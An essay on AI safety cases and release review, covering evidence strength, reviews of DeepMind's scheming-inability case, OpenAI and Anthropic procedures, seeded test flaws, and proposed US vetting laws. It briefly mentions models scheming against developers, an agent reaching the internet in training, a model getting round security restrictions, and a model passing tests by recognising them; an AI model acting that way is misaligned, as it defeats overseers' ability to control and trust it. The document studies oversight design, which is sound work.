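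A team can fill a safety case with true evidence and still learn very little about whether its system is safe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe. Passing an easy test, which 99 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of unsafe ones would pass, lowers that chance only to about 9.2 percent. Passing ten such tests lowers it to 4.1 percent if their results are independent. Passing a single hard test, which 99 percent of safe systems but only 20 percent of unsafe ones would pass, lowers it to 2.2 percent. A team that wants to show that its system is safe has an incentive to choose the ten easy tests, which also produce more documentation.

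Defenders of safety cases answer that every approval rests on some argument. An engineer who follows a standard without writing a safety case assumes that the standard covers every serious danger, and others can't criticise that assumption unless it is written down. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for such arguments, want safety-case writers to look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail, and to answer each one.

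Some of the sharpest criticism of safety cases has come from their supporters. In 2008, the year before the Nimrod inquiry reported, Tim Kelly of the University of York published a list of seven traps, which Haddon-Cave summarises. In the "apologetic" safety case, for example, developers explain away a fault because a redesign would cost too much. Kelly also warned that a safety case needs a skilled challenger as well as a skilled writer, and that the challenger is often missing. He and his colleague John McDermid advised authors to argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe.

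These replies mostly accept Leveson's diagnosis. The remaining disagreement is about whether a challenger who arrives after the case is written can undo the bias. A challenger may well find a weak step in the argument, but could easily miss a hazard that its authors never thought of. So it seems sensible to look for hazards before anyone starts arguing that the system is safe.

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that an AI model could not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, because it lacked the necessary abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers challenged this by building counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. The reviewers considered this a powerful way to counter confirmation bias in the people who wrote the safety case.

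The reviewers found that the main claim in DeepMind's case was under-specified, that it was unclear which decision the case supported, and that the tests only weakly confirmed the claims. The case needed to show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, but the tests showed how it behaved in particular tasks, and a model can fail a task and still have the ability. However, the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which are stricter than those for research.

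### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026, on safety cases for training call for several of the remedies that the critics of safety cases wanted. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges "the challenges" of making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, without quite admitting that its own fall short, and explains that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The difficulty is real, because a model in training keeps changing, and evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's. An airliner, by contrast, will behave next month much as it did in its certification tests.

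The procedure described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* requires a safety case covering how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains it, and how monitors watch it. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

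Under OpenAI's measures, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors must get enough access to verify the safety case's claims. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

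The Nimrod's safety case would have had difficulty passing this procedure. Anyone writing a dissent report would at least have had to open BAE Systems' files, and would probably have mentioned that 40 percent of the hazards were unresolved. The veto is also an improvement on the Safety Advisory Group's right to give advice. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and some of them run the research that a veto would delay.

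The value of the dissent report will depend on how freely the dissenter can write it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms for working with outsiders. The letter gives only their side, and they don't claim that OpenAI dismissed them for criticising a safety case. But employees who can't tell what the company allows have good reason to write a mild dissent report.

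Auditors' access is also in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained in December that OpenAI had limited Apollo's whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could assess that part very well and still be unable to judge a safety case that also covers containment and monitoring.

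### Anthropic's annual review

Each year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own policy, which is close to what Power called the "control of control". Anthropic is open about the limits of this review, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Such a review can be relied on to find a missed deadline, but not a flawed test. In 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Those omissions could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. Anyone could have found the delay by checking the dates, but finding the omissions took someone who understood the tests.

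A procedural review is still worth having because companies skip steps, especially when busy, and without a Risk Report the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have nothing to question. But a clean result does harm if readers take it to mean that an outsider has checked the company's judgement about risk.

That is the purpose of a different review, in which outsiders comment on the Risk Report itself. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how the company could reduce the risks further. The reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

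Anthropic must arrange a full external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold. The company announced in November that it had met that threshold. Its next heavily redacted Risk Report should therefore need one, although the policy ties the requirement to particular models and the announcement relied partly on models that don't exist yet.

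Anthropic's policy also partly answers Leveson's objection. It requires the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to report that a model poses significant risks even when competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If Anthropic stops using a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it must record the change and normally disclose it in the next report. Specialists who follow these rules will look for evidence of danger as well as safety, though they still work for a company that wants to use the model.

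### Signs of a live document

A safety document is live if people still use it to make decisions. A reader can look for several signs.

| Question | Live document | Finished form |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about it? | The people who run the system helped to write it and still consult it | The operators have never seen it |
| What happens to unresolved dangers? | Each has an owner, a deadline and limits on use until someone deals with it | They are still open at sign-off |
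| What would prove it wrong? | The authors list their assumptions and what they will do if one fails | Nothing that could happen would contradict it |
| Who argued against it? | A critic wrote objections, and the authors answered them | The authors collected only supporting evidence |
| When did it last change? | After the latest incident, update or new use | On the day of approval |
| What did it change? | A design, a restriction or a release date | Nothing |

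OpenAI did well on the third question in September 2026. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the company suspended training when an agent reached it. Almost all the answers in the right-hand column fit the Nimrod case.

New uses of a system are easy to overlook because they don't require anyone to change it. Erpenbach gives the example of a model that staff adopt to summarise documents and later use to rank or screen them. Erpenbach suggests boards ask what the system is doing now and who relies on it, as well as whether staff followed the policy.

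People can fake most of these signs. If a template has a box for objections, somebody under pressure will write a harmless objection and a confident answer underneath. The answer to the last question is harder to fake, because a delayed launch or a redesigned part leaves evidence outside the document, and a reader can ask the engineers whether the safety case influenced the change.

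## Designing a release review that can still refuse

Reviewers can't delay a launch or force a redesign unless they have enough time, evidence they can trust and the authority to say no. The failures at Boeing, NASA and the patent office suggest ways to provide these at an AI release gate, but researchers have tested few of them, and apparently none at an AI company.

In the table below, "experiment" means that researchers introduced a measure and compared the results with a group that went without it. "Observation" means that they found a pattern in what organisations already did, which could have other causes. "Argued only" means that the case for the measure rests on reasoning and individual failures.

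| Measure | Evidence | Main support or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns and pays evaluators | Experiment | Auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful, but the reform also included repeat checks |
| Someone repeats a random sample of the tests | Experiment | Part of the same reform, and never tested alone |
| Planted cases keep reviewers alert | Experiment, with mixed results | Tested on people searching images, not on committees |
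| Each reviewer has a limited number of cases | Observation | Patent examiners approved more applications, and worse ones, when they had less time |
| Reviewers fix thresholds before seeing results | Observation | Comes from medical trials |
| Each reviewer's dissent goes on record | Observation | Korean boards usually stopped or changed a proposal when a director voted no |
| Only the riskiest cases get full review | Observation | Saves time, but with an unknown effect on detection |
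| Applicants correct the file during the meeting | Observation | Saves time, but with an unknown effect on detection |
| Incomplete evidence means refusal | Argued only | The Challenger launch shows the danger of the opposite rule |
| Reviewers compare past approvals with later incidents | Argued only | Serious incidents are rare, so feedback is slow |

### Rules to settle before the review

People who have already seen a slightly bad score can usually think of a reason to accept it. Medical researchers could once do something similar by running a trial and then deciding which result to emphasise. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers registered that outcome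 publicly in advance. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

An AI company could write down its pass mark before testing starts and give a dated copy to its board and the outside evaluator, who could then check the results against it. METR couldn't make that check at OpenAI, which didn't share its thresholds for biology.

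If reviewers must refuse a release when the evidence is incomplete, the company also has to define "complete" in advance. Otherwise a nervous reviewer can always ask for one more test. A list of required evidence protects the applicant from this, and it lets the reviewer refuse over a missing test without having to prove that the test would have found something. If the panel is late, the release should wait, which gives executives a reason to hire more reviewers.

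Extra staff matter because, when a gate refuses by default, overloading its reviewers delays releases. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and found that high workload and low staffing lengthened approval times. If a company limits reviewers to one file at a time and has too few reviewers, a queue will form. The queue is annoying, but it lets executives see a shortage that skimmed reviews would hide.

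Recording dissent takes almost no effort. Each reviewer can write down a conclusion before the group discusses the file, so nobody has to be the first to object. The board can then receive all the conclusions along with the decision.

After an incident, an investigator should check whether the warning was in the approval file, was somewhere else in the company, or didn't exist yet. Reviewers need more time or skill if they overlooked the warning, and better access to information if they never received it. The investigator should also read files from releases that went well. A warning sign found in eight of ten files that preceded incidents doesn't distinguish those releases if it also appears in 80 percent of the other files.

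Because disasters are rare, reviewers could also predict more common events, such as whether the company will need an emergency fix within a month. They would then get regular feedback, which helped forecasters in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

### Planted cases at airports

Airport security screeners have the same difficulty as release reviewers, since hardly any of the bags they see contain a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes for the planted images, which are to show screeners threats more often, give them regular feedback, and let managers measure how many threats they detect.

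CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre that studies airport security, describes a study of planted images in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate first fell by 2 percent, then declined faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore performance, so an airport that measures the decline can plan shifts around it.

Planted cases are less likely to make people better at the task itself. *XRIndex*, a paper on a test for selecting screeners, cites experiments in which the rarity of threats changed how willing people were to report one, but not how well they could tell threats from harmless objects. If planted cases only reverse that change, they will produce more false alarms as well as more detections.

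To see how large this effect could be, suppose each bag gives a screener an impression of danger. The impressions follow a bell curve, and threats score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless bags. If her threshold for reporting a bag makes her miss 30 percent of threats, she will wrongly report 7 percent of harmless bags. If planted images make her lower that threshold until she misses only 7 percent of threats, she will wrongly report 30 percent of harmless bags. An airport can open a suspicious bag in a few minutes, but a release panel's false alarm might cause weeks of delay.

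Planted cases need care even as a measurement. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. A release panel might face six planted cases a year, far too few to rank its members, but the company could pool several years of results to judge the panel as a whole.

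### Building seeded tests for a release gate

A tester could start with the file of an older model that the company has already released safely, change the names and dates, and introduce one flaw that would make the release unsound. For example, the tester could:

- withhold an unfavourable evaluation, leaving only a reference to it elsewhere in the file, to see whether reviewers ask for missing evidence
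- remove several failures from a summary but leave them in the detailed logs, to see whether anyone reads past the summary
- replace the results of a hard test with those of an easier one that has a similar name, to see whether reviewers know what a good result proves
- add a false assumption to the safety case, such as that the model can't reach the internet, to see whether anyone checks it.

The tester should prepare as many files without a planted flaw as with one. Before each test, the tester should give a sealed description of the flaw to someone outside the panel, such as the head of internal audit. Otherwise people could argue afterwards about whether the reviewers found the right problem.

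Reviewers may recognize a test file because they remember the old model it is based on or know that no new one is due. A test is easier to disguise as a small update because a company makes more of those. For large releases, the company could ask a second panel to review the altered file as an exercise, although that panel would know it was being tested. Nobody should plant false results in the file of a model that is about to go on sale, because if the tester forgot to remove them, they could cause a bad release decision.

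Even careful reviewers can miss a flaw. If the tester removed every trace of an unfavourable evaluation from the file, the panel could have found it only by looking elsewhere. Testers should therefore count flaws that were visible in the file separately from those that weren't.

### Sorting by risk

A company that makes a hundred small updates a year can't give each one a month-long review. Ethics boards deal with this problem by sorting cases into different levels of review. According to Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*, the university's IRB completed 9 full-board reviews in the third quarter of 2026, about 7 percent of its cases. It also completed 32 expedited reviews and 81 exemption decisions.

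Sorting saves less time than we might expect. UC San Diego's *Expedited Review* (2024) compares median review times at eight large universities. The medians averaged 16 days for exempt studies, 38 for expedited studies and 64 for full-board reviews. But at one university, the median was 55 days for expedited reviews and 54 for full reviews. One reason, UC San Diego suggests, is that staff assume expedited research needs the same approach as everything else.

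Boards also disagree about how much review the same study needs. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one hospital improvement study at 14 sites. Twelve boards approved it through expedited review, and two took it to a full meeting. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* cites a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 boards, of which 24 gave it full review and 7 expedited review. Two of those boards picked at random would have chosen different types of review 36 percent of the time. Some boards must have either held a full meeting on a study that didn't need one or let a study that did need one go through with a single reader.

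At a release gate, the second mistake is the dangerous one. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to an existing model, the kind of change that a sorting rule might send for light review.

To catch such mistakes, a company could give full review to a random tenth of its supposedly low-risk updates. Sampling finds mistakes slowly, though. If 3 of 100 updates needed full review, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them only 27 percent of the time. The sorting rule therefore has to be good from the start. It should rely on facts that a product team can't easily misrepresent, such as whether the model has gained internet access or a new tool. Any reviewer should be able to move an update up to full review, but moving one down should require two people.

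### The real-time IRB

The Medical College of Wisconsin tried to shorten the wait for full review without reducing how much its board read. In its *Real-time IRB Experiment*, researchers attended the board's meeting, corrected their application while the meeting continued, and brought it back for a decision the same day.

Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* reports that the new process cut approval time from 70.6 days to 20. Under the old process, a trivial mistake, such as a consent form with the wrong number of participants, could take a week or two to resolve. Now a researcher could walk across the room to a computer and fix it. The meeting took three to ten minutes longer on average. The board handled only one such study per meeting because it needed an extra staff member to guide the researchers through the process.

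Board members found real flaws this way. In one study, researchers planned to hide which drug a patient was getting by covering the IV bag. A pharmacist on the board pointed out that the drug came in a bottle, and the researchers worked out a solution at the meeting.

The 71 percent figure probably exaggerates what the process would do for an average study. At first, researchers qualified only if, in the previous two years, boards had approved at least three of their studies at the first meeting, and such teams were likely to be quick anyway. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026) still requires an experienced team member and limits the process to departmental priorities that need full committee review. It also requires teams to finish all other necessary reviews first, so some of the waiting may happen earlier.

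Inviting researchers to board meetings may not be enough by itself to speed up reviews. *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes a comparison of 125 studies in which boards that invited researchers were not significantly faster than boards that didn't. But at one board that stopped inviting them, approvals took considerably longer. The Wisconsin board also had experienced applicants, extra staff and sponsors who could agree to changes by telephone.

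None of these reports measured whether the faster board missed more flaws. One of the college's original aims was to "guarantee against tabling", meaning that the board would not put off a decision. This is worrying because a board that can't postpone a decision has lost its easiest way to act on a doubt. An AI company could copy the practice of making corrections at the meeting without that guarantee, and ask the developers to leave before the vote.

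### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that operates customers' software. The main worry is that the model will get around security restrictions to finish a job. The developer decides to accept this in fewer than 1 percent of test tasks designed to tempt the model. Three reviewers each have 20 hours a week reserved for this review, or 240 hours in total over four weeks.

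| Days | What happens | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers set the test and pass mark and give a copy to the board; an independent fund assigns and pays an evaluator | 12 |
| 2–8 | The evaluator gives the model 500 tasks that the developer has never seen; reviewers read the safety case separately and write down their first opinions | 45 |
| 9–11 | The evaluator repeats a random tenth of the developer's own tests; reviewers question staff and read records of internal use | 24 |
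| 12–14 | Reviewers see the results, meet the developers and vote | 15 |
| 15–26 | The developer changes the model; the evaluator runs 1,500 new tasks | 30 |
| 27–28 | Reviewers vote again | 12 |

The plan uses 138 hours and leaves 102 for unexpected work. A panel working all year could handle at most 13 such reviews, so a company with more high-risk models than that would need a second panel.

On day 1 the reviewers set the pass mark at no more than one failure in 500 tasks. A model that breaks the rules in 1 percent of such tasks would pass only 4 percent of the time.

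The model fails three times in 500. The developers point out that this is only 0.6 percent, which is below the limit. But a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would fail three times or fewer in about one test out of four, so the result is too weak to show that the model is under the limit. If nobody had fixed the pass mark in advance, the developers might well have won this argument two days before a planned launch.

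Two reviewers vote to refuse. The third would approve because two of the failures involved harmless files, and explains this in a note to the board. The model stays unreleased because the chief executive can't overrule the panel without a recorded board vote.

The developers then prevent the model from changing its own permissions and apply again. A second attempt gives an unsound model another chance to pass by luck, so the reviewers set a stricter limit of six failures in 1,500 new tasks. If the change had no effect and the true failure rate were still 1 percent, the model would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing either test. The model fails four of the new tasks. The panel approves a release to 1 percent of customers, followed by everyone else a week later if monitors find nothing serious.

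The refusal set the company back two weeks, and the reviewers were partly to blame because their first test was too small. A good model with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent would fail that test 26 percent of the time, but the larger test of 1,500 tasks only about 3 percent of the time. If the company was able to run the larger test, it should have started with it.

These figures assume that the model behaves during the tests as it would with customers. A model that recognises the tasks as tests could pass both rounds, so the reviewers also read records of its ordinary work.

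### What strict review costs

Delay is expensive even when the reviewers are right to be careful. Suppose a company releases twelve models a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being unsound. A two-week review costs $5 million a day in lost business and lost benefits to customers, and raises the share of unsound models caught from 40 to 90 percent. Reviewing all twelve models costs $840 million a year and stops an average of 0.12 more unsound models. The review is worth its cost only if an unsound model would do at least $7 billion of harm on average.

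If the company can identify the three riskiest models, and they account for 80 percent of the danger, the cost falls to $210 million and the break-even point to about $2.2 billion. A strict review is easily worthwhile for a model that could plausibly cause what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm, but hard to justify for an update that changes a model's tone.

Applicants cause some of the delay before approval. In Patel and colleagues' study, local researchers took 45 days on average to submit their applications, and the boards then took 14 days to approve them. An AI developer could save time by starting its safety case during training.

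Outside reviewers may not know enough to be useful. Gomez, Buick and colleagues point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that auditing a model itself takes scarce specialists, and that the findings soon go out of date as people discover new ways around its safeguards. Audits of how a company makes decisions are cheaper and stay valid for longer. A company might therefore hire specialists to test each major model, and ask ordinary auditors to check once a year that the reviewers' votes and deadlines were real.

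To protect secrets, Gomez and colleagues suggest precautions such as time limits and secure rooms, much like those Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. These may slow auditors down, but working under them is better than relying on a summary the applicant wrote.

A strict gate can also push risky work outside its scope, as happened with American merger notification once smaller deals were exempt. An AI company could split a large upgrade into several small updates, or keep a powerful model for its own staff. Reviewers can partly prevent this by adding up the changes since the last full review and covering internal use. They can do little about customers who move to a less careful developer.

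Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. They suggest making clear to everyone what the board does and doesn't check.

Some problems are also much easier to find after release. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, 1,000 tests have a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about ten examples on the first day. Some ethics boards also check research after they approve it. According to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, each panel at a Thai medical faculty visits the site of one approved study every year, usually a high-risk one.

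Monitoring works best for failures that are common, visible and reversible. It detects a catastrophic failure only after it has happened. A company could therefore leave minor faults to monitoring and use the gate for harm that can't be undone. Releasing a model in stages lets the company use both the gate and monitoring.

### Company gates and mandatory vetting

The US order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary programme of pre-release examinations and said explicitly that it did not create a licence for new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request,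 and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

The government evidently can stop a release, but it's less clear that it does so for good reasons. Sexton writes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that officials acted against Fable after another company found a way around its safeguards, and that no systematic evaluation had shown it to be more dangerous than other models. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. An official who blocks a company's models because of a political quarrel would block the sound ones too, and is as much a rubber stamp as one who approves everything. Nobody can check a decision against a threshold that the government keeps secret, and in August five senators complained about the administration's standards in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On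 Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

Several proposals would put government vetting into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, which are private firms, would do the testing.
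- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to refusal by default, because a model could not be released without approval. The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope, including internal use, which a review at public release would miss. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

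Sexton compares testing by a government agency with testing by licensed private firms. The agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year under either system. The table compares both options with a company's own gate.

| | Company gate | Government agency | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
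| Delay | Executives set the schedule | Some agencies take years | Probably faster, unless a block has to wait for an official |
| Skill | Staff know the model best | Too little money and staff at present | Can compete for specialists, but few exist |
| Secrets | Full access to the company's information | Easiest access to classified information | Harder access to classified information |
| Activity elsewhere | Rivals may have weaker gates | Could cover every developer in the country, but not foreign ones | The same, and developers may look for a lenient verifier |
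| After release | The company sees problems first | Needs reports or a right to inspect | Could keep checking under contract |
| Main source of bias | Sales | Politics | Fees from developers |

Letting developers choose and pay private verifiers would repeat Gujarat's original mistake. Sexton warns that this could turn the verifiers into rubber stamps. A regulator could instead assign them and pay them from a levy on all developers.

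The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have given a verifier 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk it found, and the Secretary could then have suspended the model. Sexton objects that the bill never required anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should go ahead. A verifier with an ambiguous result, like the three failures in the example, might have had nothing to report, and the developer could have released the model.

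Some AI companies want firmer rules too. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September request included independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so overriding them would not remove an existing approval gate.

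OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract in December and still release several models before the auditor reports.
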